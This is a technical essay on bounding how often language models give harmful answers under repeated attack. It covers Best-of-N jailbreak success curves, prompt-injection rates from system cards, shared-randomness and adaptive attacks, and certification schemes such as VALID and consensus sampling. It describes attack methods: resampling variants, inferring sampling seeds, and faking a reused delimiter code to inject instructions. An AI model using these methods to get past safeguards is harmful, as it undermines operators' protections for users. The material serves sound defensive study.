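The power law came from measurements before anyone derived it from a distribution of rates. In 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, with a new variant of the request each time. They found that the success rate roughly followed

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly the same as the unbroken share, so this is the Beta curve's power law with b in the role of α. Forecasts for text requests, made from the first 1,000 attempts, missed the result at 10,000 by 4.4 points on average. Across text, images and audio the average error was 4.6 points. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that attackers eventually broke most often.

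The models in that study are old, but its measurement of how often successful prompts work again still helps in interpreting such curves. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain words, worked for 0.6% of the requests, while 10,000 varied attempts per request worked for 78%. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they worked about 20% of the time. At least some prompts therefore had a harm probability of 20% or more, far above the average over the variants. An adaptive attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it, so the average rate of first successes doesn't limit the rate of later ones.

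In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that there is a clean power law. Biroli models the targets' rates as log-normal. This distribution has far fewer extremely small rates than a Beta distribution with a small α, so the hard targets run out sooner as attempts accumulate. On a log-log plot, the unbroken share therefore falls increasingly steeply, whereas a power law would give a straight line.

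With the values that Biroli fitted for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 37% of targets remain unbroken under the formula after 100 attempts and about 0.4% after 10,000. The exponent rises from about 0.5 to about 1.5 between those points. A power law with the same value and slope at 100 attempts would leave 3.7% unbroken after 10,000, nine times as many, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the attacker's success rate.

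The evidence for the log-normal model is good within the range tested. Fits to at most 100 variants per request predicted results at 10,000 variants, under two judges and on requests that Biroli had held out. However, the tests covered open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the tests varied the prompt in a way that requires access to the model's internals. A smaller test that changed the text itself supported the same structure. SABER's published forecasts stop at 1,000 attempts, where the two curves can still be hard to tell apart.

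Biroli also offers an explanation for earlier reports that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once only that request is left, each further attempt has the same chance of breaking it. The unbroken share then shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt. The change may therefore reflect the length of the list more than the model.

Both curves assume that attempts on a target are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Biroli excludes attacks that learn from their failures, and the success rate of such an attack can rise faster than either curve. The bound 1 − (1 − δ)^T covers these attacks because its proof lets the attacker learn anything from earlier answers. However, the bound requires a δ that holds for every prompt.

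Repeating a prompt adds little information if the sampling randomness stays fixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one part of their own test sent the same prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Neither x nor r in f(x, r) changed, and the answers differed only through small irregularities in the server's batching, so the 100 draws were in effect one draw. A success rate at 100 attempts computed from such data is really a success rate at one attempt, and can make a model look much safer than it is.

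As a simple check, Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of draws. In their corrected experiments this share was typically 0.97 to 1.00. A low share is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't always mean a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Some cards now report success rates at several numbers of attempts, which can be compared with the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model with different safeguards, appeared on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of newer versions in November.

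The card's repeated-attempt tests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. The security firm Gray Swan ran one test with 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios. The table compares the measured success rates with those expected if the rates were equal.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, equal rates | 15 attempts | 15, equal rates |
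|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.05% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The predictions for Fable 5.1 use the card's counts, 5 successful attacks in 7,124 runs (0.07%), instead of its rounded 0.1%. The curve matches the equal-rates formula almost perfectly, but starting from 0.1% would predict 1.0% after 10 attempts and 1.5% after 15, making growth appear to slow. The match doesn't show that all scenarios were equally hard. When every scenario's rate is so low that even 15 attempts rarely succeed, the success rate after k attempts is close to k times the average single-attempt rate, however much the rates vary. With only five successes, the 95% interval for the single-attempt rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.16%, even if all runs were independent.

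The other two models have success rates high enough to show the slowdown, and rounding can't explain it. Even a single-attempt rate of 0.35%, the lowest that rounds to 0.4%, would give Opus 5 a success rate of 5.1% after 15 independent attempts.

An older model shows the effect much more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every target had the same success rate per attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures doesn't match well either, since it gives about 85% at a hundred attempts. Some targets must have been much harder than it allows. For Claude Opus 4.6, in a test where the model controlled a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8%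 for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 without safeguards. With equal rates, attacks would have succeeded on practically every target within 200 attempts.

These rates depend on the test as much as on the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model, but Gray Swan had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the safeguards were set up differently.

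The card also reports tests in which an attacking program had many attempts at each scenario. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column shows the expected number of scenarios with at least one success if every scenario had the same success rate.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal rates |
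|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control, with probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |
| Coding, no probes | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Coding, with probes, stronger attacker | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 40 |

Probes are additional detectors that inspect what a tool returns, such as the contents of a file, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the coding test with probes, 164 of 8,000 attempts (2.05%) succeeded, across 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If every attempt had independently had a 2.05% chance of success, the chance of no successes in a given scenario would have been 0.9795²⁰⁰, or 1.6%. About one of the 40 scenarios would then have had no successes, but 22 had none. The other 18 had an average success rate of about 4.6%.

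Fitting a Beta distribution to the average success rate of 2.05% and the 22 scenarios that survived 200 attempts gives α ≈ 0.19 and β ≈ 8.9, but two numbers are not enough to check the fit. Under this distribution, 1,000 attempts would break about 24 scenarios and 10,000 would break about 29. For any one of the 22 survivors, 200 independent failures show only that this attacker's success rate is below about 1.5%, not that it is zero.

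These results depend heavily on the attacker. After Gray Swan trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks, the program broke 36 of the same 40 scenarios with probes on, including at least 18 of the 22 that had held for 200 attempts. A curve fitted to the first attacker's results can't predict this, because the new attacker has different success rates.

The coding figures also describe a system in which a safety classifier passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 produced about 95% of the valid answers. Without probes, attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. We can't conclude that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier determined which requests reached it.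 For a user, the relevant f(x, r) includes the classifier, both models and the probes, and p(x) is the harm probability of the whole system.

With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this supports an upper bound of about 0.27% on the average success rate of these attacks in these scenarios. At 0.27% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 260 attempts, so finding no successes in a test of this size doesn't rule out that repeated attacks could work.

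Anthropic calls 200 attempts per scenario a deliberately permissive test, partly because repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. A simple model shows how much that can help. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that each failed attempt gets the attacker's account blocked with probability d, and that all draws are independent. However long the attacker continues, the chance of success before the block is

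p / (p + d · (1 − p)).

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of being detected and getting the account blocked (d), the attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is about one in 10,000, no matter how many attempts they plan. But if p is 2.05%, as in the coding test with probes, the same 1% risk of detection leaves the attacker a 68% chance of success. Blocking accounts also works only as long as accounts are hard to get. In the one-in-a-million case, an attacker with 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of success.

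## Queries that share randomness

The bound 1 − (1 − δ)^T for T queries holds only if the system draws fresh randomness for every answer. Many systems reuse some randomness across queries, and then the harm probability of each query no longer determines the risk over all T queries.

### The same risk per query, different joint risks

Suppose someone sends 50 queries to the diagonal system, where the answer is harmful if the seed equals the prompt. Each query has exactly a 1% chance of a harmful answer.

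- If the system draws one seed for all 50 queries and the prompt is the same every time, all the answers are the same. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1%.
- If it draws a fresh seed for each query, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, whether or not the prompts differ.
- If it draws one seed for all 50 queries and the prompts are all different, the seed matches one of them with a probability of 50%.

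These cases span the whole possible range, because the joint risk can't be lower than the largest individual risk (1% here) or higher than the sum of the risks (50%).

The upper limit is a usable guarantee against a pre-committed attacker. Let x₁, …, x_T be prompts that the attacker fixes before the system draws anything, and let R be all the randomness the system will use, however the queries share it. Write Eᵢ for the set of values of R that lead to a harmful answer to xᵢ. The probability of Eᵢ is p(xᵢ), and some answer is harmful exactly when R falls in at least one of these sets, so

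Pr[at least one of T answers is harmful] ≤ p(x₁) + … + p(x_T) ≤ T · δ.

This is the union bound again, applied to the queries sent rather than to all possible prompts. It holds however the sets overlap and requires only that each query's randomness, considered alone, has the right distribution.

Sharing randomness therefore weakens the developer's guarantee only a little if the attacker is pre-committed. With δ at one in a million and 10,000 queries, the bound is 1% with shared randomness and 0.995% with independent randomness. The gap is widest when T · δ is about 1, where the bounds are 100% and 63%.

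### How a harmless answer breaks the sum bound

An adaptive attacker sends the prompt 0 to the diagonal system, which uses the same seed for every query. If the seed is 0, the answer is harmful. Otherwise the system prints the seed, say 37, which is a harmless answer. The attacker then sends 37 and gets a harmful answer. The attack always succeeds within two queries, although the sum bound limits the probability of success to 2%.

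The proof breaks where it replaces the probability of each set Eᵢ with p(xᵢ). The harm probability p(37) is 1% because prompt 37 fails on one seed in a hundred. But this attacker sends 37 only when the seed is 37, so

Pr[f(X₂, r) ∈ H | X₂ = 37] = 1, while p(37) = 0.01,

where X₂ is the attacker's second prompt. With fresh randomness the two numbers would be equal, because the new seed would be independent of everything the attacker had seen.

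One repair is to add up the risks of all the prompts that the attacker might send. In the example, these are the prompt 0 and the 99 possible second prompts, so the sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, which is the exact risk. If a service shows only "blocked" or "released", there are at most 2^T − 1 different prompts that an attacker with a fixed strategy might send over T queries, so the total risk is at most (2^T − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this bound is useless after 20 queries, and if the service answers in ordinary prose, adding up the risks is useless after one answer.

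Woodruff and Zhou (2026) explain in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that the method works better when outputs rarely change. For example, a program that reports a growing total to within a factor of two changes its reported number only a few dozen times, even over a very long stream.

The all-prompts-at-once guarantee holds unchanged when queries share a seed. If no prompt gets a harmful answer with the seed drawn, learning the seed doesn't help the attacker. In the column system, where only seed 0 causes harm, sharing the seed reduces the risk. The table gives an attacker's best chance of getting a harmful answer in 50 queries.

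| Randomness and attacker | Diagonal system | Column system |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh seeds, adaptive attacker | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| One shared seed, pre-committed attacker | 50% | 1% |
| One shared seed, adaptive attacker | 100% | 1% |

### Learning a hidden sketch from its answers

The most thorough work on this problem is on data sketches, which are small random summaries of large databases. A sketch draws its randomness once and reuses it to answer many queries.

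Woodruff and Zhou illustrate the danger with a simple sketch for the sum of squares of a list of n numbers. The program gives each position a hidden random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies each number by its sign, and adds the results. The square of this total equals the sum of squares on average, for any list fixed in advance. But if each number's own sign happens to match the hidden one, the estimate is far too high.

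An attacker who may submit many lists can find the signs. A list with ones in positions 1 and i and zeros elsewhere gives an estimate of 4 if the signs at those positions agree and 0 if they differ. For a list of 1,000 numbers, 999 such queries reveal every sign relative to the first. The attacker then submits a list of ones and minus ones that match the signs. Its sum of squares is 1,000, but the estimate is 1,000,000.

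Practical sketches store and combine many such totals, which makes each answer more accurate and hides the signs better. But *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2018; first presented in 2013) proves that an adaptive attacker can make any linear sketch fail unless it is almost as large as the input. A linear sketch stores m numbers, each a weighted sum of the n input numbers, with weights fixed at the start. The attack takes a number of queries polynomial in m, and it works even if the program only has to distinguish short inputs from much longer ones, where length is the square root of the sum of squares.

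In each round, the attacker sends random inputs and keeps those that the program classifies as long. The program overestimates the length of inputs that line up with the hidden weights, so the kept inputs lean slightly towards those weights. Each kept input carries very little information, but a statistical method for finding their common direction combines many of them into one vector that lies almost entirely along directions the sketch measures. The attacker looks for more of these directions in later rounds. After finding nearly all of them, the attacker can choose inputs that avoid them, and the sketch then retains too little information to tell short inputs from long ones. The attack takes only polynomial time, so cryptographic methods that are secure only against feasible computation can't prevent it.

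An attacker may hardly need to adapt queries to earlier answers. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu et al., 2022) presents an attack on a popular sketch for finding the largest entries in a dataset. Each query before the last contains two equally large entries plus random noise, and the sketch has room to report only one of them. The attacker adds up the noise from every query in which the sketch left out entry 1. In the final query, entry 1 is by far the largest, but the summed noise hides it and the sketch fails to report it. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of independent rows in the sketch. Only the final query depends on earlier answers, so an attacker might prepare it just by watching ordinary use.

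### How many queries several copies can answer

An obvious defence is to keep many independent copies of the sketch and use a new one for each query. This again gives each query fresh randomness, so a million queries need a million copies.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (2020) introduced a more efficient method that uses every copy for every query. The program collects an estimate from each copy and returns a randomised median, chosen so that replacing any one copy would hardly change the probabilities of the possible answers. This is differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, applied here to protect the copies' random numbers. The attacker learns a little about each copy from every answer, but the total leakage grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The next query therefore remains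 nearly independent of any particular copy.

In Woodruff and Zhou's version of the proof, each copy answers a given query correctly with probability at least 2/3. Even after many adaptive queries, with high probability at least 17/30 of the copies (about 57%) are still right about each new one, so the median is right too. Answering Q queries takes about √Q · log²(nQ/δ) copies, where n is the size of the problem and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

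The logarithmic factor can cancel the savings. If n and Q are both a million and δ is 1%, the factor is about 1,000 with natural logarithms, and the formula gives about a million copies. That is no fewer than using a new copy for each query, so the savings appear only with more queries.

Once the copies have answered as many queries as they safely can, the program must replace their randomness. Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary*, do this at regular intervals. They also describe a problem much like the diagonal system. At each step, an attacker bans a string, and the program must output a string that isn't banned, together with the result of a slow calculation on it. If the attacker chose the bans in advance, the program can pick a random string at the start and keep giving the same output, because the attacker almost certainly never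 bans that string. An adaptive attacker reads the string and bans it, which forces a new calculation.

Two papers from autumn 2026 largely settle how many adaptive queries a sketch that estimates length can answer. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that about m² adaptive queries break any fixed linear sketch of m numbers, where failure means a fixed relative error such as 10%. The attack works even if the answering program has unlimited computing power, has access to the weights and the attacker's method, and changes its rule after every query. The private median already withstands about m² queries, so no other way of answering can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a sketch of 1,000 numbers can answer about a million adaptive queries, whereas the number of queries it can answer is exponential in m if they are fixed in advance.

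A sketch can answer fewer queries if its answers must be more accurate. For a relative error of α, the attack on a sketch of m numbers takes about m + α²m² queries. The smallest useful sketch has about 1/α² numbers, so the attack on it takes about 1/α² queries. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a sketch of that size that stays accurate for about that many queries, and they checked their results with the proof assistant Lean. At an error of 1%, one sketch of roughly 10,000 numbers can answer roughly 10,000 adaptive queries, using a program that remembers its earlier answers.

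The same paper covers testers who reuse data. Suppose a developer collects a sample of a model's answers and measures what share of them each new version of a filter would block. The sample is shared randomness, and a developer who adjusts the filter after every result can end up with a filter that works well only on that sample. The table shows how many sampled answers are needed to keep 10,000 such measurements accurate to within 1 percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

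| Method | Formula for k questions and error α | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| New sample for each question | k/α² | 100,000,000 |
| Earlier methods for reusing a sample | √k/α² | 1,000,000 |
| Gribelyuk and colleagues' method | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

The new formula nearly matches a proved lower limit, so there is little left to gain.

The limit for linear sketches applies only while the randomness stays fixed. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, traces this weakness to drawing all the random numbers at the start. The paper's program starts new independent sketches while the data arrive. It stays accurate against an adaptive attacker throughout a stream whose length is polynomial in n, using memory that grows only polylogarithmically with n. Many researchers had expected such a program to need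 memory proportional to n.

Fresh randomness doesn't remove every effect of adaptivity, because a program's state can also carry information from one step to the next. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (Cohen, Gribelyuk et al., 2026) studies a clustering method that flips a new coin for each data point but publishes the cluster centres chosen so far. An attacker who watches the centres can raise the expected clustering cost, but only by a factor slightly smaller than the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in the data. The published centres play the same role as the conversation history in a chatbot's prompt.

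These theorems don't give a query limit for language models. A median, like a majority vote, could protect a filter that scores text, but not a chatbot that writes prose.

### Fixed seeds, secret codes and stored answers

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request. If an operator leaves the same seed in place for all users, a prompt that gets a harmful answer once will get it every time, for every user.

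A chatbot's answers can reveal the random numbers behind them, even though it doesn't print its seed as the diagonal system does. In the three-token example at temperature 1, if the dart method produces an answer that begins with "That", the first random point lies between 0.90 and 0.99. An attacker who can compute the model's probabilities, for instance because the weights are public, can choose further harmless prompts that each halve this range. Ten of them narrow it to a width of less than 0.0001. Later tokens reveal their points in the same way. The attacker can then test prompts on a private copy of the model with nearly the same points and send only one that works.

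A defence can also rely on a secret random value. Suppose an operator puts a random 64-bit code before and after any text from the web and tells the model to treat everything between the codes as data. An attacker who knows the code can fake the end of the data and add instructions after it. Each guess is right with probability about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the chance that a million guesses fixed in advance include the code is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. But if the operator reuses the code, one harmless answer that quotes it lets an attacker get past the defence in later requests. Drawing a new code for each request prevents this.

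Queries also share randomness when a service stores its answer to a prompt and returns it to everyone who sends that prompt again. Suppose 10,000 people send a prompt that has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. If the service generates a fresh answer each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. If it stores the first answer and reuses it, the chance falls to 0.01%, but a harmful answer would reach all 10,000 people. The expected number of harmful answers is one in both cases.

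Some caches might also reuse an answer stored for a similar prompt. The new prompt's p(x) then does not apply to the answer, because the model generated it for a different prompt. Caches that store only the network's intermediate calculations leave the sampling randomness fresh, although they can change the rounding.

### Requests in the same batch

Servers process many users' requests together in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why this makes answers vary even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order the software uses depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Processing the same set of requests in the same way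 would give the same results, but a single user can't see or repeat the other users' requests.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

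*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, May 2026) examines whether batching also changes refusals. It combines four studies at temperature zero that compare a model's answers to the same prompt under different batch conditions. The prompts include harmful requests and, as a control, ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

Kadadekar's first study scored 31,410 answers from three small models, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety verdict changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for the control questions. A single reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were errors by the automatic scorer, such as misreading a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

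A larger study, with 15 models and 127,224 records, found no general tendency for safety verdicts to change more often than other verdicts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. The type of safety training had no detectable effect.

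Another of the studies kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect of the batch's composition on safety, but the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. If the requests in the remaining cases had not, the test could have missed an effect of about 20 points among those that did. Of the 31 changes in which a verdict moved clearly towards safe or unsafe, 28 were towards unsafe. That is a reason for further testing, but 31 cases are too few to estimate the size of the risk.

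In the last study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose verdicts had changed before. With the standard software, 22 (40%) changed again, and with software that makes results independent of batch size, none did. This is strong evidence that rounding caused these changes, at least for three small models on one type of chip. Across all the safety prompts, the first study's automatic scorer had found changes in about one case in 200. That average is a poor guide to an attacker's chances, because an attacker can look for prompts whose verdicts change and resend them when the server's load is different.

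A developer can include the batch conditions in the guarantee by writing the answer as f(x, r, b), where b stands for the batch sizes and anything else about the other requests that affects the rounding. If the harm probability is at most δ for every prompt and every b, the bound for fresh randomness holds even for an attacker who controls the server's load, provided b is fixed before the seed is drawn. In many systems, however, requests join and leave the batch while the model is writing, so an attacker who sees the answer appear word by word could change b partway through. The proof would have to cover those changes too.

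## Bounds on harmful output that hold for every prompt

The bounds for repeated queries assume a δ that limits the probability of harmful output for every prompt. No amount of testing can establish such a δ, but a few methods prove one by changing how the system picks its answers. They limit how much more likely any answer can be from the system than from a reference, a second model that either never reads the prompt or is much less likely to produce harmful output.

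Write M(y | x) for the probability that the system answers prompt x with y, and S(y | x) for the reference's probability of the same answer. Suppose that for every prompt and every answer

M(y | x) ≤ B · S(y | x),

where B is a fixed number. Adding up both sides over all harmful answers gives p(x) ≤ B · S(H | x), where S(H | x) is the reference's harm probability. If B is 1,000 and the reference does harm once in a billion answers, the system does harm at most once in a million. The inequality holds for every set of answers, so the developer doesn't have to write out the harmful set H.

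If the reference depends on the prompt, an attacker can look for a prompt that raises S(H | x), so the developer still needs a bound on S(H | x) that holds for every prompt. If the reference doesn't depend on the prompt, the attacker can't change its probabilities, but B has to be large. For example, if there are a million questions and no answer is correct for two of them, then for at least one question the correct answers have a total probability of at most one in a million under the reference, because its probabilities add up to at most 1. A system that always answers that question correctly needs a B of at least a million.

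### A guide model that never reads the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a reference of this second kind to keep a chatbot on its topic, so that a health service's bot can't help with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, combines a capable model L with a small guide model G, which has learned only from texts on the permitted topic. For each prompt x, the program does the following:

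1. L reads x and draws an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The program computes L(y | x) and G(y), the probability that the guide would write y with no prompt at all.
3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most kN, the user gets y.
4. Otherwise L draws another answer. After T failed tries the program returns "Abstained".

The number k limits, in bits per token, how much likelier L may make an answer than the guide does. With k = 2, L may make an answer up to four times likelier per token, on average. In an example from the paper, L gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 per token if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. The ratios per token are 2 and 10, or 1 bit and 3.3 bits, so k = 2 separates on-topic from off-topic answers of any length. A fixed limit on the ratio for the whole answer wouldn't, because an on-topic answer of 100 tokens has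 a larger total ratio (2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰) than an off-topic answer of 20 tokens (10²⁰).

The guarantee, Theorem 1 of the paper, is that for every prompt x and every answer y

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The program can return y only if y passes the test, meaning L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Each try therefore returns y with at most that probability. There are at most T tries, so the program returns y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). With k = 2, N = 20, T = 1 and G(y) = 10⁻³⁰, the bound is 2⁴⁰ · 10⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸.

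Emde and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the off-topic answer "The cow drinks milk". If the prompt tells the model to repeat that sentence, the model is almost certain to produce it, and the test then rejects it. The attacker has to find a prompt that makes the sentence less likely, such as a question about which animals drink milk, and even the best such prompt can't raise the system's probability of outputting the sentence above the bound.

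### From one answer to all harmful answers

The bound applies to one answer at a time, which is the threshold meaning of safety. To limit p(x), we have to sum the bound over the harmful set. If all harmful answers have N tokens and the guide gives them a total probability of G(H), the sum is 2^(kN) · T · G(H). With k = 2, N = 20, T = 1 and G(H) = 10⁻⁶, the sum is about 1.1 million, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The next table shows how small G(H) would have to be for the sum to limit p(x) to 1%.

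| Answer length | 2^(kN) with k = 2 | Largest G(H) that limits p(x) to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 50 tokens | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |
| 200 tokens | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹²³ |

The method itself has this weakness, not only the proof. Suppose there are 10²⁴ harmful answers of 20 tokens, and the guide gives each a probability of 10⁻³⁰, or 10⁻⁶ in total. An attacker finds a prompt that makes L always write one of these answers, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Each answer is then a million times, or about 2²⁰ times, as likely under L as under the guide, which is far below the limit of 2⁴⁰. The program accepts them all, so the attacker gets a harmful answer every time, even though each answer's probability is far below its certified limit of 10⁻¹⁸. An attacker might try to create such variety by, for example, asking for randomly chosen synonyms.

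Emde and colleagues mention the sum over the harmful set but call it intractable because the set is too large and too hard to describe. Instead, they certify the worst single answer, which they approximate with the worst one in a test set. They therefore prove the claim for every prompt but check it only on a sample of answers.

For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year from a given set, the suggested limit to certify is about 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic is right for a single answer, but if a million different off-topic answers each reached the limit, the service could give off-topic answers to one request in a thousand, or about 315,000 a year.

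The harmful set also depends on the prompt, which the guide does not take as input. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" to a question about how often to file a return. The guide will assign that answer a high probability, so the program may also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. An attacker can exploit this by asking a question to which an ordinary on-topic sentence is a dangerous reply. Training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would help, because the answer would then mention showering and the guide would assign it a low probability.

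### What the certificate costs in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide was a model with 184 million parameters, trained from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic answers came from a general-knowledge dataset. With k set so that the program wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, in every test 95% of the off-topic answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the bound for the median off-topic answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability L alone gave it after an ordinary prompt.

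Tighter certificates make the program reject more on-topic answers. With a single try, it had to reject 15% of them to bring the bound for every off-topic medical answer in the test set below 10⁻⁵. On a medical benchmark, L alone scored 73.4%. When a question counted only if L got it right and the program also accepted the correct written answer, the score fell to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. The ten-requests-a-second service needs a limit between these two. Allowing more tries recovers many of the wrongly rejected answers, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of tries, T.

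The program separated topics best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones. That setting did not give the best certificate, because its bound includes a factor of about 41 per token.

VALID is also poorly suited to preventing harm within the permitted topic. Emde and colleagues warn that a small guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can probably stop a model from discussing other subjects but can't align it. A medical guide model would probably assign a fatal dose of a drug nearly the same probability as the correct one.

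### Sampling only where several models agree

Consensus sampling takes its reference from a group of models, all of which read the prompt. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for dangers that nobody can see in an output, such as a secret message in an image or a subtle flaw in a long program. The developer has m models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round the program picks a model at random, draws an answer y from it and asks every model how likely it was to give y. It returns y with probability

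(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all m probabilities).

Otherwise it starts another round, and after R rounds it abstains.

With three models, two of them safe, the program accepts an answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all three. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.014, these averages are 0.011 and 0.012, so the program accepts it 92% of the time. If the safe models give an answer probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹² and the third model gives it 0.5, the program accepts it with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

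To bound the risk, consider one round. The chance of drawing y is the average of all m probabilities, and multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest. For any group of s models, that is at most the group's own average for y, because no s models can have a lower average than the s lowest. Adding up over the harmful answers, the chance of a harmful answer in one round is at most the group's average harm probability. The best choice of group is the s safest models, and there are at most R rounds, so

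p(x) ≤ R · (average harm probability of the s safest models on x).

If the two safe models have harm probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ and R is 10, the risk is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the third model does. Unlike VALID's bound, this one covers the whole harmful set and doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The safe models can differ from prompt to prompt.

The program abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues show that if two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, Z is at least 0.1. Reducing abstentions to 1% may then take 44 rounds, which makes the risk bound 44 times the safe models' average risk. They prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention. Two harmless models that write in slightly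 different styles may almost never give a long answer similar probabilities, in which case the program would nearly always abstain. It is much better suited to short factual answers and yes-or-no decisions.

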